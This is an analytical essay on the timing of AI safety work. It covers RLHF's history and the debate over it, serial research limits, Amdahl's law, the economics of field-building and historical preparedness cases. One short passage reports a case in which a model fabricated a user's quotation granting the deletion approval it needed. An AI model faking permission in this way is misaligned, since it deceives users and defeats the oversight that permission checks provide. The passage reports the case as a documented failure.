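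Impact penalties were meant to stop a system from doing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. Suppose a robot can take a fast route that breaks a vase, for a reward of 10, or a slow route that doesn't, for a reward of 8. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed penalizing each action by how much it would change the system's ability to achieve a set of extra goals, compared with doing nothing. If breaking the vase changes that ability enough to incur a penalty of 5, the fast route is worth only 5 and the robot takes the slow one.

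There is little sign of this method in frontier training either. The calculation is easy on a small board but much harder for an agent that edits software, because nobody knows which extra goals to choose, and doing nothing for an hour isn't a clear baseline. Christiano has a broader explanation for why so much older work went unused. He thinks much of it dealt with problems that RLHF already solves, and would be necessary only if human feedback were far too expensive. With RLHF, for example, raters who dislike broken vases can give low scores to behavior that breaks them.

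Developers also try to prevent damage by requiring permission for risky actions, but a model can fabricate that permission. Anthropic reports a case in which Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval to delete something and made up a quotation in which the user gave it.

### Survivors, and who else might have invented them

These cases can't provide a success rate, because people are more likely to remember the methods that survived. Suppose researchers proposed 40 safety methods before 2019 and four are now in use. Someone listing them in 2026 might remember all four but only six of the other 36. On that list, 40% of the methods would have carried over, when the true figure is 10%. People still talk about all the methods described here, so the true success rate is probably lower than these cases imply. They therefore can't confirm or refute Ord's guess that early work was worth less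 than a tenth as much as later work.

The cases suggest that early work is less exposed to nearsightedness when it assumes little about later systems. Preference learning needs only outputs that people can compare, and dictionary learning needs only a network whose activity researchers can record. Safe interruptibility, however, relied on a particular way of learning, and impact penalties relied on a world simple enough to calculate them in. Descriptions of problems also lasted better than solutions. These patterns come from a handful of cases, but researchers will soon be able to check them on many more, because AI agents now find methods on small models and people then retry those methods on larger ones.

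Even when a method is in use, its early developers may have made little difference if others would have invented it in time. Preference learning is the disputed case. Researchers had been working on reinforcement learning from human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, and Christiano and colleagues closely followed a 2012 paper in how they collected comparisons, so others would quite likely have rediscovered the method later. But Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements.

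Christiano still defends the work. He thinks it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before dealing with the basic ones, partly because few people will take an interest in a method's subtle failures when nobody has built the method. He also thinks that researchers gained practice in turning theory into working systems, and that debate and other proposals use the same technical parts. (An early paper may also draw new people into the field, whether or not anyone uses its method.)

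Christiano's critics think the work did harm by making AI more profitable. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared, argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT led to on the order of $10 billion in extra AI investment. Christiano replied that training on good example dialogues would have worked about as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Critics later cited Sydney, Microsoft's erratic chatbot of early 2023, as a sign of what happens without RLHF, but they were guessing about how Microsoft had trained it. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

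The argument depends on whether someone else would soon have developed RLHF. Christiano thought so, and named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself motivated by safety, and that the only other company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. He also recalled that people used to defend their RLHF work by saying it probably wouldn't happen without them. If RLHF was coming anyway, the early researchers did little harm, but they also can't take much credit for its use in frontier models.

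The objection Christiano found most compelling is that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on approaches that work better on small models. Most of the methods that were supposed to build on RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3 and seem to have started working only on later models. Christiano defends the early work mostly on the grounds that it helped later research. Ord gave the same reason in 2014 for doing some research early.

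## Research steps that more workers cannot speed up

Some research steps have to happen in sequence. The calendar time they take is called serial time, and extra workers cannot shorten it. If a safety problem needs ten years of serial time, people who start five years before transformative AI will finish too late, however many of them there are. Christiano defends early RLHF research partly on the grounds that nobody could study the method's subtle failures until somebody had built it.

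Ord compared this to building a skyscraper. Each storey rests on the one below, so a builder who wants a tall tower by a certain date has to start early, even if she could hire a thousand people in the last month. He also cited *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), which draws on Fred Brooks's experience of managing a huge software project at IBM. Brooks argued that people and months are not interchangeable, and that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Some tasks can't be divided. Even when a task can be, newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. A team of 5 contains 10 pairs of people, while a team of 50 contains 1,225.

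Ord was less certain about this consideration than any other in his 2014 essay. He thought it obvious that people shouldn't save research labour until the last possible year, but he didn't know how far ahead they had to start. The business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. A couple of years hardly affected his advice when he thought most of the risk was decades away, but it matters a lot to someone who expects transformative AI within five years.

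### Soares on serial and parallel research

Others think the delays are much longer. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment), offered a toy model in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). In it, aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four projects that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. The projects would finish just in time if advanced AI were 26 years away, but all four would fail if it came two years sooner, even if the people who hastened it completed all 900 person-years of parallel work in exchange.

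Soares was responding to researchers who say their work does good on balance because it advances alignment more than it speeds up AI. He thought most of them were giving up serial time in exchange for parallel work. A larger group of researchers could make up the missing parallel work later, but could not recover two lost years of serial time.

Soares's rule of thumb is that research is easier to do in parallel the closer it is to observing how present systems behave, because many people can make observations at once. Research is more serial when it depends on finding the right concepts. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity without years of rethinking the basic ideas. He also thinks that some fields advance only when a new generation has learned the existing framework well enough to see its flaws and is still young enough to look for another. If alignment needs three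 rounds of this, five years will not be enough, no matter how much money and talent arrive.

Adding researchers may also speed up progress less than expected because strong newcomers tend to start their own research directions. Quadrupling the number of researchers could then produce four times as many unfinished approaches rather than finish one approach in a quarter of the time. Having more approaches raises the chance that one is right, but each still takes a minimum number of years.

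The numbers in the toy model are invented. Some readers of the essay objected that Soares took his examples from mathematics and theoretical science, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering can go much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. A defender replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that many engineers could work on it in parallel once somebody does. Another reader doubted that a full theory is necessary. If people have rough methods that work on systems slightly more capable than today's, they can use those systems to improve the methods before building the next ones.

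Soares's argument also depends on alignment having more serial work left than AI development does. If building advanced AI and aligning it each take 25 years of sequential steps, safety researchers who start now will finish in time. This assumption seems plausible if companies can reach transformative AI mostly by scaling up and adjusting present methods, but the toy model describes only one of the two fields.

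Speeding up AI today may not reduce the total serial time available. If Christiano is right that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later, researchers regain some of the lost time nearer the deadline, when they have better models to study. But Soares expects at most a handful of years between the first rough form of human-level AI and the deadline, which is enough for many experiments but not for a series of ideas that takes 25 years to develop one after another.

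### Two formulas for the cost of a fixed step

Computer scientists have a formula for the same problem, which they call Amdahl's law after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Suppose that a share *s* of a project takes a fixed amount of time and the rest goes *N* times faster. Then

overall speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

If 20% of a project's time goes to steps that more workers cannot speed up, making the rest ten times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1/(0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 3.6. Even with unlimited AI labour, the speedup cannot exceed 1/0.2, or fivefold.

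| Speedup of the rest | 5% fixed | 20% fixed | 50% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 20.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If a research multiplier of 10 applies to all but 20% of a twelve-month project, the fixed 20% still takes 2.4 months and the rest takes about one month. The project therefore takes about 3.4 months, compared with about five weeks if the multiplier applied to all of it. The fixed part grows from 20% of the researcher's time to 71%. Shortening it by a month would save slightly more time than AI help that finished the rest instantly.

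Amdahl's law treats each step as either fixed or fully open to speeding up. Economists often use a smoother formula, in which progress grows in proportion to labour raised to a power below one. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, discusses how much faster AI research would go if AI did all of it. In the comments on the essay, Greenblatt says he used a power of 0.4 because it was around the harshest penalty on added labour he had heard of, and that he believed it came from studies of software engineering. At 0.4, ten times as much labour gives 2.5 times as much progress, and 50 times as much gives about 5 times. At a milder 0.7, 50 times as much labour would give about 15 times as much progress.

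Under the power formula, a researcher who starts late can always catch up if she has enough AI labour, but under Amdahl's law there is a ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research, so she may not be able to. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that a ceiling exists at any given moment, though better tools can raise it. For example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise the ceiling by letting them test many changes at once.

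Software that coordinates teams of AI agents might do the same for research. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied where the limit is. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and finding the size at which extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work.

### Where the delays come from

A chain of ideas is the delay Soares worries about most, but safety research has others.

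**Long training runs** are hard to speed up because part of the computation has to wait for earlier parts. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but ten times as many chips generally won't make one run ten times faster, because moving data around becomes the limit. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* put the length of a frontier training run at about three months in early 2025. At that pace, a team that has to train a model, study it for a month and use the lessons to train the next can complete three rounds in a twelve-month crunch time. If AI reduced the month of study to an hour, the team could complete about four. This limit matters most for methods that change how a company trains a frontier model from the start. Many other safety experiments need only a small model or a short period of extra training.

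Some experiments have to wait for better models. RLHF looked unpromising on the language models of 2017, and researchers could not test debate on real arguments until models improved. More workers would not have helped in either case, and an earlier start would have helped only by letting people prepare the experiment. The need to do research steps in order is therefore a reason to begin now only when the first step is already possible.

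**Human review.** People often want to check AI's work before they build on it. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) used data from 1,819 academics and found that scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. An AI safety result may need more careful review than most, since a misaligned system could have produced it.

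A finished safety method protects nobody until AI companies use it. Their staff may have to fit it into the training process, show that it doesn't damage the product and persuade managers to adopt it. If the method belongs in a law or an industry standard, governments and standards bodies have to act too. With other technologies, these steps have often taken years.

### AI researchers that think faster

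The main reply to Soares is that AI systems can be faster than people as well as more numerous. A system that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could do 25 years of thinking in six months, so it might be able to work through a long chain of ideas during crunch time.

Greenblatt and Lifland support this by comparing three imaginary companies. A normal company has a year to do AI research and 10 million AI chips. A slow company has about a week and fewer researchers, but 500 million chips, so both have the same total computing power to spend. Most people would expect the slow company to achieve much less. An automated company also has the same total computing power, but it has more researchers, and they work fast enough to do 50 years of work in one. They argue that anyone who thinks losing so much serial time would severely limit the slow company should expect the automated company to gain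 a great deal.

In this argument, making researchers faster helps more than increasing their number by the same factor. If the number of researchers is raised to the power of 0.4, having 50 times as many is equivalent to making the original team about 5 times faster. This reduction doesn't apply to making every researcher think 50 times faster.

The comparison overstates the value of fast thinking. The slow company would do badly partly because a large training run doesn't fit into a week, and faster thinking wouldn't solve that problem for the automated company. One reader proposed a fairer version, in which the slow company has the same calendar time as its rivals but its staff work for only a small part of it, while its computers can keep training models throughout. The reader expected this company to achieve a lot more than the original slow one, though still much less than the automated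 one.

Greenblatt doubts that a shortage of computing power would hold automated researchers back much, because the amount used in AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, and research had kept advancing across that whole range. A critic in the same discussion replied that the scarce resource is experiments near the size of the largest models, and that their number hadn't grown in the same way because the added computing power mostly made each one larger.

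Fast thinking also helps only if the thinking is good, and Trammell points out that copies of one model share their biases. He suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr. If Soares is right that progress in alignment depends on somebody abandoning a bad framework, a million copies that all accept the framework could do centuries' worth of thinking without questioning it. However, Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human ones, since developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain.

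Faster thinking helps most with chains of pure thought and leaves most of the other delays in place. A fast AI researcher can choose better experiments and learn more from each, which may reduce the number of training runs it needs, but it can't make a given run finish sooner without faster chips or a more efficient method. It still has to wait for models that nobody has built. People will read its results at human speed, and companies and governments will adopt them at their own pace. If a 25-year project includes five years of such waiting, thinking 50 times faster shortens it to about 5.4 years, which is a big improvement but still too long for a crunch time of one year.

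A company could remove the delay for human review by having AI do the review instead, but it would then be relying on the systems whose safety is in question.

### Bottlenecks in laboratories and software

AI already speeds up some parts of research enough for scientists to notice the parts it doesn't. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

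Scientists spend part of the time they save with AI checking its output. Codreanu told Peter Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking what the AI produced, and 46% spend more than a quarter (*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 2026). A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking is left with a little over five.

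The survey records what scientists believe about their own work, and Hall notes that it may include too many frequent AI users because the researchers recruited participants through online panels. A longer backlog can be useful if it gives scientists more good ideas to choose from, even though they can't test them all. In an interview for Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu said that the study hadn't examined the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected many were worth considering.

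AI safety should suffer less from physical bottlenecks than biology does, because its experiments run on computers. Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields can go from hypothesis to result entirely on computers, although the supply of computing power and good benchmarks still limits them. But running a test on a computer doesn't make the answer reliable. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Safety research has problems of both kinds. Agents can quickly score a training method on a public test for deception, as Chen and colleagues' agents did, but finding out whether a model that passes will behave well over a year of real use is more like running a clinical trial.

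Projections of faster science can also hide serial delays, because they may measure total output rather than the time one result takes. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) models what would happen if AI did all the non-physical work in science. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the model gives a 15- to 16-fold rise in output in some disciplines, but only a three- to fourfold rise in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry, where physical work takes about 40% of researchers' time. If physical work takes that share of a single project's time, Amdahl's law limits the project's speedup to 2.5 times. Anthropic's estimate is probably higher because it measures how much science a fixed budget can fund, and money saved on analysis could pay for extra laboratory work. A laboratory can run many experiments side by side without finishing any of them sooner, so the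 extra output does little to help someone who needs a particular result before a deadline.

Software offers better measurements than the survey, since its records show what people actually did. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced these changes:

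- 17.3 times as many lines of code.
- 180% more commits, which are saved bundles of related changes.
- 50% more projects worked on.
- 30% more releases, which are packaged versions for people to use.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes before they go into a product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. This elasticity measures how well more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, with zero meaning not at all. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, so the estimate implies a tighter bottleneck. For example, if a stage depends equally on code and human review, unlimited code would double output under Amdahl's law but raise it by only about 26% at an elasticity of 0.25.

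The bottleneck isn't permanent. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and later tools have had effects at later stages of the process. The study couldn't measure software quality directly, and it left out software that companies write for their own use. New apps became more common in app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four stores that Demirer and colleagues examined. Either many of the extra apps weren't very good, or people need time to find and adopt them. A crunch-time team with a hundred new safety methods could face the same two problems, and it would have to work out which methods were good before asking a company to use them.

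## Early work that steers and enlarges later work

Ord gave serial time as one reason for spending labour early, but he was more confident about three others: course-setting, self-improvement and growth. Early work of these kinds gives later research a better direction, more skilled researchers or more of them, so it can be useful even if it doesn't solve a safety problem itself.

### Direction, skill and numbers

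Course-setting is early work that sets the direction of later effort. Suppose 50 researchers have ten years left and are following an approach that will turn out to be useless. Persuading them to switch after two years saves 400 person-years of work, while persuading them after eight saves only 100. Ord's own example was a movement that trains specialists to fight one risk when it should be building up labour it can use more generally.

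Self-improvement means gaining a lasting ability that takes little effort to keep up. A researcher who learns statistics at 25 can use it for longer than one who learns it at 50. Ord also counted political influence and better-run organisations as self-improvement, and he thought making a movement less likely to collapse was particularly important.

Growth, through investment or recruitment, increases the labour available later. Money that earns a few per cent a year above inflation buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can grow faster, because recruits recruit others until most of the easily reached people have joined. Ord thought that an early hour of movement-building could well produce a hundred extra hours of labour later. An organiser achieves that ratio if she spends 100 hours recruiting someone who works in the field for five years, at 2,000 hours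 a year, and who wouldn't otherwise have joined.

Nearsightedness affects growth the least, since money and supporters are easy to redirect. Skills are somewhat less flexible, because a trained researcher can change problems, but some of what she knows may apply only to the old one. Nearsightedness affects course-setting the most, since choosing a direction requires looking ahead. Even so, people can sometimes tell that a plan is bad, or that they should keep their options open, long before they know which plan is right.

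Ord thought it quite plausible that early labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value. If he meant ten times as much as an hour of later research, then an early hour of growth work is worth about a hundred early hours of research, because he discounted early research tenfold. Both tenfold figures are guesses, and he assumed that growth would have decades to produce results.

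### When training researchers beats doing research

Field-building is early work that increases the number, skill or resources of later researchers, so it covers both self-improvement and growth. Whether it beats direct research depends on how much time is left and how many researchers it really adds.

Suppose ten experienced people can either do safety research, producing ten researcher-years of work a year, or run a programme that trains 20 researchers a year. Of those 20, 16 go into safety research, but perhaps 12 of the 16 would have done so anyway or took jobs that someone equally good would have filled. The programme then adds four researchers a year, who start work the year after they train.

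After *T* years, direct research has produced 10*T* researcher-years, and the programme has produced 4 × (1 + 2 + … + (*T* − 1)) = 2*T*(*T* − 1). The table also shows the results if the programme adds only two researchers a year, or if all 16 are additional.

| Years until the deadline | Direct research | Training, 2 added a year | Training, 4 added a year | Training, 16 added a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
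| 3 | 30 | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 180 | 720 |
| 20 | 200 | 380 | 760 | 3,040 |

With four added a year, direct research is better over three years and training is better over ten or 20. The ranking flips at six years, when each has produced 60 researcher-years. In general,

years until the ranking flips = 1 + 2 × (staff ÷ researchers added per year)

If the programme adds two researchers a year, training overtakes direct research at 11 years, so direct research still produces more over ten. The same is true if it adds four who each do half as much as their teachers would have. If it adds all 16, training is ahead before the end of the third year. The table also doesn't account for people leaving the field. If a tenth of the added researchers left each year, the programme that adds four would produce about 450 researcher-years over 20 years instead of 760, still more than double the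 output of direct research.

The staff figure should include mentors as well as the people who run the programme. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced ones, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. If each mentor spends a tenth of their research time on mentoring, that alone takes as much time as ten full-time researchers would work during the cohort.

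80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) gives a much more favourable example. BlueDot Impact, which has seven staff and runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time safety jobs. If the courses made each of the 1,000 about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot has added the equivalent of 100 careers. If all seven staff had worked there for five years, that would be nearly three careers per year of staff time, and training would overtake direct research in under two years. But the 10% is an assumption, and at 1% training would take eight years to overtake direct research.

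The table counts every researcher-year equally, regardless of when it happens. A 2023 model commissioned by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety instead treats research as worth 20% less with each year that passes. This discount is based on the claims that new research areas often grow exponentially at first, and that someone who joins a field of three people can influence its direction far more than someone who joins a field of 300. At that rate, a year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, perhaps because there will be better models to study, a year of research today would be worth only 0.23 of a year done then.

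If research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, the programme that adds four researchers a year overtakes direct research after between eight and nine years, rather than six. If research gains 20% a year instead, the programme overtakes it after between five and six. Direct research is still worth more over three years in both cases, so the disagreement about when research is worth most matters less here than how many researchers the programme actually adds.

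### From a few dozen people to a thousand

The AI safety field has grown quickly, though no one has used the same method to count it throughout. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) collected earlier estimates and added a new one by listing organisations and estimating the staff of each. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* repeated the exercise three years later.

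| Year | Technical safety work | Policy, governance and other work |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 30 | no estimate |
| 2020 | about 50 | no estimate |
| 2021 | under 100 | no estimate |
| 2022 | about 300 | about 100 |
| 2025 | about 600 | about 500 |

The jump between 2021 and 2022 is partly due to the 2022 count including more organisations. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, also put the total at about 400. The rise from 300 to 600 technical workers, about 26% a year, is a better guide to growth because both figures come from similar counts.

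Even the 2025 figure is rough. It omits people who work on safety at organisations that don't call themselves safety organisations, including many academics, and counts some people who spend only part of their time on AI risk. Using a broader definition, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* (February 2026) estimated that a few thousand people were working on the most important challenges from AI.

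Growth curves going back to 2000 are less reliable still. The 2022 count assumed that each organisation grew in a straight line from nothing to its current size, so its figures for earlier years are mostly guesses based on founding dates. The 2025 analysis used a different assumption and got higher figures for the same years.

### What the early work caused

The field's growth after early field-building doesn't show that field-building caused it, because AI also became far more capable and famous over the same period. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the growth to the surge of interest in language models, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruitment and training.

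Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the usual example of early work that changed the field's course. It argued that people might be unable to control an AI much more intelligent than themselves. The philosopher Will MacAskill attended seminars for the book in 2012 and 2013 and found them frustrating, because he thought the ideas were unrealistic and would have little effect. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had been wrong. He said the work had been enormously influential and that most people using its ideas didn't know where they came from.

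MacAskill's account is more credible because he is admitting a mistake. But he gave it as a reason for his current work, early research on other problems that advanced AI might bring, so he has some interest in believing that such research is useful. He was also describing the book's influence on ideas, which is hard to measure and may be quite different from its influence on the number of researchers.

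A 2023 survey by the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives some evidence about recruitment. It asked people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or likely to, what had most influenced their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the funder's staff, reports that only 12 of the 329 respondents listed Bostrom's writing among their top four influences, while 82 listed a university group. Bostrom's influence could be larger than that, since the book may have inspired the people who ran the groups. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy in his first week at university in 2015 and later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. But when asked what had mattered most, he named people who already took AI safety seriously, personal grants and MATS.

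"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, changed the field's course by setting out five research problems that machine-learning researchers could start on with the systems they already had. It illustrated them with a cleaning robot. The problems included how to stop the robot from knocking over a vase or from hiding a mess to earn its reward. Some early methods that addressed problems on this list reached frontier models, and some didn't.

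It is hard to say how much of that research the paper caused. Amodei and Paul Christiano co-wrote it and also worked on the 2017 experiments with human preferences, which they might well have run without first publishing a list of problems. Whether the paper set the course of later work depends on its effect on outsiders, but a later researcher who cites it may only be explaining why her existing work is relevant to safety.

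There is more data on training programmes, but it has the same weakness. In the Coefficient Giving survey, 60% of respondents listed among their top four influences a programme or organisation that the funder's field-building team supported. Some respondents came through those organisations, and all of them knew the funder was running the survey. The survey also couldn't show how many of them would have found another way into the field.

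*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) looked at 17 training programmes. At least $70 million has gone into such programmes in the field, but none of the 17 had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who didn't take part. The author points out that a job placement adds to the field only if the graduate wouldn't have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have taken the job. Participants can guess whether they would have got there without the programme, but only employers can say who else they would have hired.

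MATS published more than most of the 17. It surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 46% replied. According to MATS, 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. But 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend, which suggests that many were keen enough to have entered the field anyway. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, replied to the audit that its main goal is to get people into safety careers faster. That adds less research than recruiting people who would never have joined the field. A programme that gets 20 people into the field six months sooner adds ten researcher-years in total, however far off the deadline is.

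Programmes could learn more by comparing the applicants they barely accepted with those they barely rejected. These two groups should be similar, because early judgements of promise aren't very accurate. When a senior researcher looked back at 60 junior researchers, the two who had done best had first been rated "below average" and "somewhat above average". Most programmes are too small to run this comparison alone, but several could combine their records.

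### Research done for its side effects

Direct research can also build the field by earning academic respect and keeping a movement going. Ord thought it would be extremely difficult to keep a movement going if its subject stayed abstract for a long time, since donors and recruits want to see people making progress on something.

Doing research also trains judgement, which may be the side effect later researchers need most. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. They found research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and plan projects of the right size, the hardest skill to teach. They also said that safety organisations were short of senior people to supervise juniors. A field that moved all its experienced researchers into recruitment would therefore have nobody to train the next mentors. A researcher who works with two students does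 both research and training, though the table treats them as alternatives.

Early research can produce tools that other people use, as later work on debate used RLHF. The Center for AI Safety expects benchmarks and other tests to be especially durable because they depend little on how a system works inside. However, the gridworlds didn't last as tests.

Someone who justifies a project by its side effects should choose and run it to produce them. A project with students, published code and results that outsiders can check will do more for the field than a private one that answers the same question. If they would drop the project on learning that nobody else would join it, read about it or reuse its tools, they should judge it as field-building and compare it with a training programme.

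### Wrong directions and fast growth

Early work can lock a field into a mistake. If someone who joins a field of three has an outsized influence on its direction, they can steer it toward bad ideas as well as good ones. Students learn their mentors' methods, and organisations hire people who can carry on existing projects. In the MATS interviews, technical organisations mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments within established research plans. Training more of these people expands the work the field is already doing.

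Field-builders can reduce the risk of lock-in by teaching general skills and by supporting people who disagree with the main approaches. MATS suggested that training people who can set new research agendas may be worth more than training people to work on existing ones. But this only helps if somebody gives the dissenters money and jobs. Lock-in is also a reason to examine the field's direction before enlarging it, since it is easier to persuade 30 people to change course than 600.

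Ord warned in 2014 that a movement that grew too quickly might have more noise relative to good work, lose its core values or become more likely to collapse. This is now a practical concern for AI safety. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 safety research fellows in 2026, while the whole field had about 1,100 people in 2025. Interviewees told MATS that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers.

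Average quality can fall without reducing the amount of good work. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* applied a standard rule for how publications are distributed among researchers and found that doubling the number of researchers also doubles the number of very productive ones. The rule measures publications rather than progress, and it assumes that newcomers are as able as existing researchers. Dilution does harm when newcomers use up mentors' time or make good work harder to find. Programmes that train supervisors or bring in experienced people from other fields avoid much of that harm.

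### If the deadline comes first

Growing the field achieves nothing if transformative AI arrives before the new researchers do any work. In "Broad Timelines", Ord accepts this but thinks people give it too much weight. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book project keeps about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. He applies similar reasoning to founding a research field, completing a PhD and training students.

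People often have one option that is several times better than the next, so a 20% loss may not change their choice. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after she allowed for the deadline. His example of a slow success is AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. (People are less likely to tell stories about fields that never took off.)

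The 80% figure is too high for a training programme, because much of the programme's benefit comes long after the first five years. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, so work a new researcher does after that has less than an even chance of being done in time.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, there is a 20% chance that the deadline is three years away, a 30% chance that it is ten and a 50% chance that it is 20, a rough version of Ord's forecast. Direct research then produces 136 researcher-years on average, while a programme that adds four researchers a year produces about 436. Direct research is the better choice only if a researcher-year is worth more than about 84 times as much in the three-year case as in the others. If the programme adds only two researchers a year, its average drops to about 218 and the threshold falls to about 18 times.

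About 380 of the programme's 436 researcher-years come from the 20-year case. By then AI may do most of the research, in which case extra human researchers could add much less than calculated. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* thought perhaps half the people who start in safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. Others replied that much of the value of new people comes from policy and communication, and that new recruits often do useful work in under a year. If that is right, the best field-building for a short deadline is to quickly train people who already have most of the skills they need, and a PhD is worthwhile mainly if the deadline turns out to be long.

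## Defences built years before the threat arrived

Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet check whether early work on its risks was well timed. But people in other fields have prepared for hazards years or decades ahead, and some of the results are now known. Five cases are especially well documented. For each, we can ask how long people had, what they knew about the threat when they started, which early work they ended up using, and what they could not have produced in a late rush.

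| Hazard | Early warning | Main preparations | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers that break encryption | 1994 | Standards competition, 2016 to 2024 | Not yet |
| Large asteroid | 1980 | Surveys from 1998, deflection test in 2022 | No large impact known to be coming |
| New coronavirus | 2003 | Vaccine design, 2013 to 2017 | Late 2019 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1933 | Secrecy campaign from 1939 | 1945 |
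| Genetically altered bacteria | 1971 | Conference in 1975 | The feared dangers never appeared |

### Encryption for a computer that nobody has built

In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer break the public-key encryption that protects most online communication. Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers can. Nobody is known to have built a large enough one yet. But cryptographers could see from Shor's algorithm which mathematical problems they had to stop relying on, such as factoring large numbers, and start looking for others.

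The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a project on replacements in 2012. NIST (2016) called for proposals by 30 November 2017, and NIST's *Candidate Quantum-Resistant Cryptographic Algorithms Publicly Available* (2017) announced 69 submissions a month later. The agency planned three to five years of analysis, with draft standards two years after that. It published the drafts on schedule in 2023, and NIST (2024) released the first three standards in August 2024, 30 years after Shor's discovery.

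Most of the candidates were never used. NIST chose four of the 69 in 2022. That year, its *Third Round Status Report* moved a scheme called SIKE into a fourth round of evaluation. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE with an attack that took about an hour on an ordinary computer and relied on a theorem from 1997. SIKE had been under public review for more than four years.

Some of the early work that survived began for other reasons. One of the three standards, a backup method for digital signatures, descends from Ralph Merkle's 1970s designs, which predate any worry about quantum computers. The main encryption standard is based on a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that goes back to Oded Regev's 2005 work.

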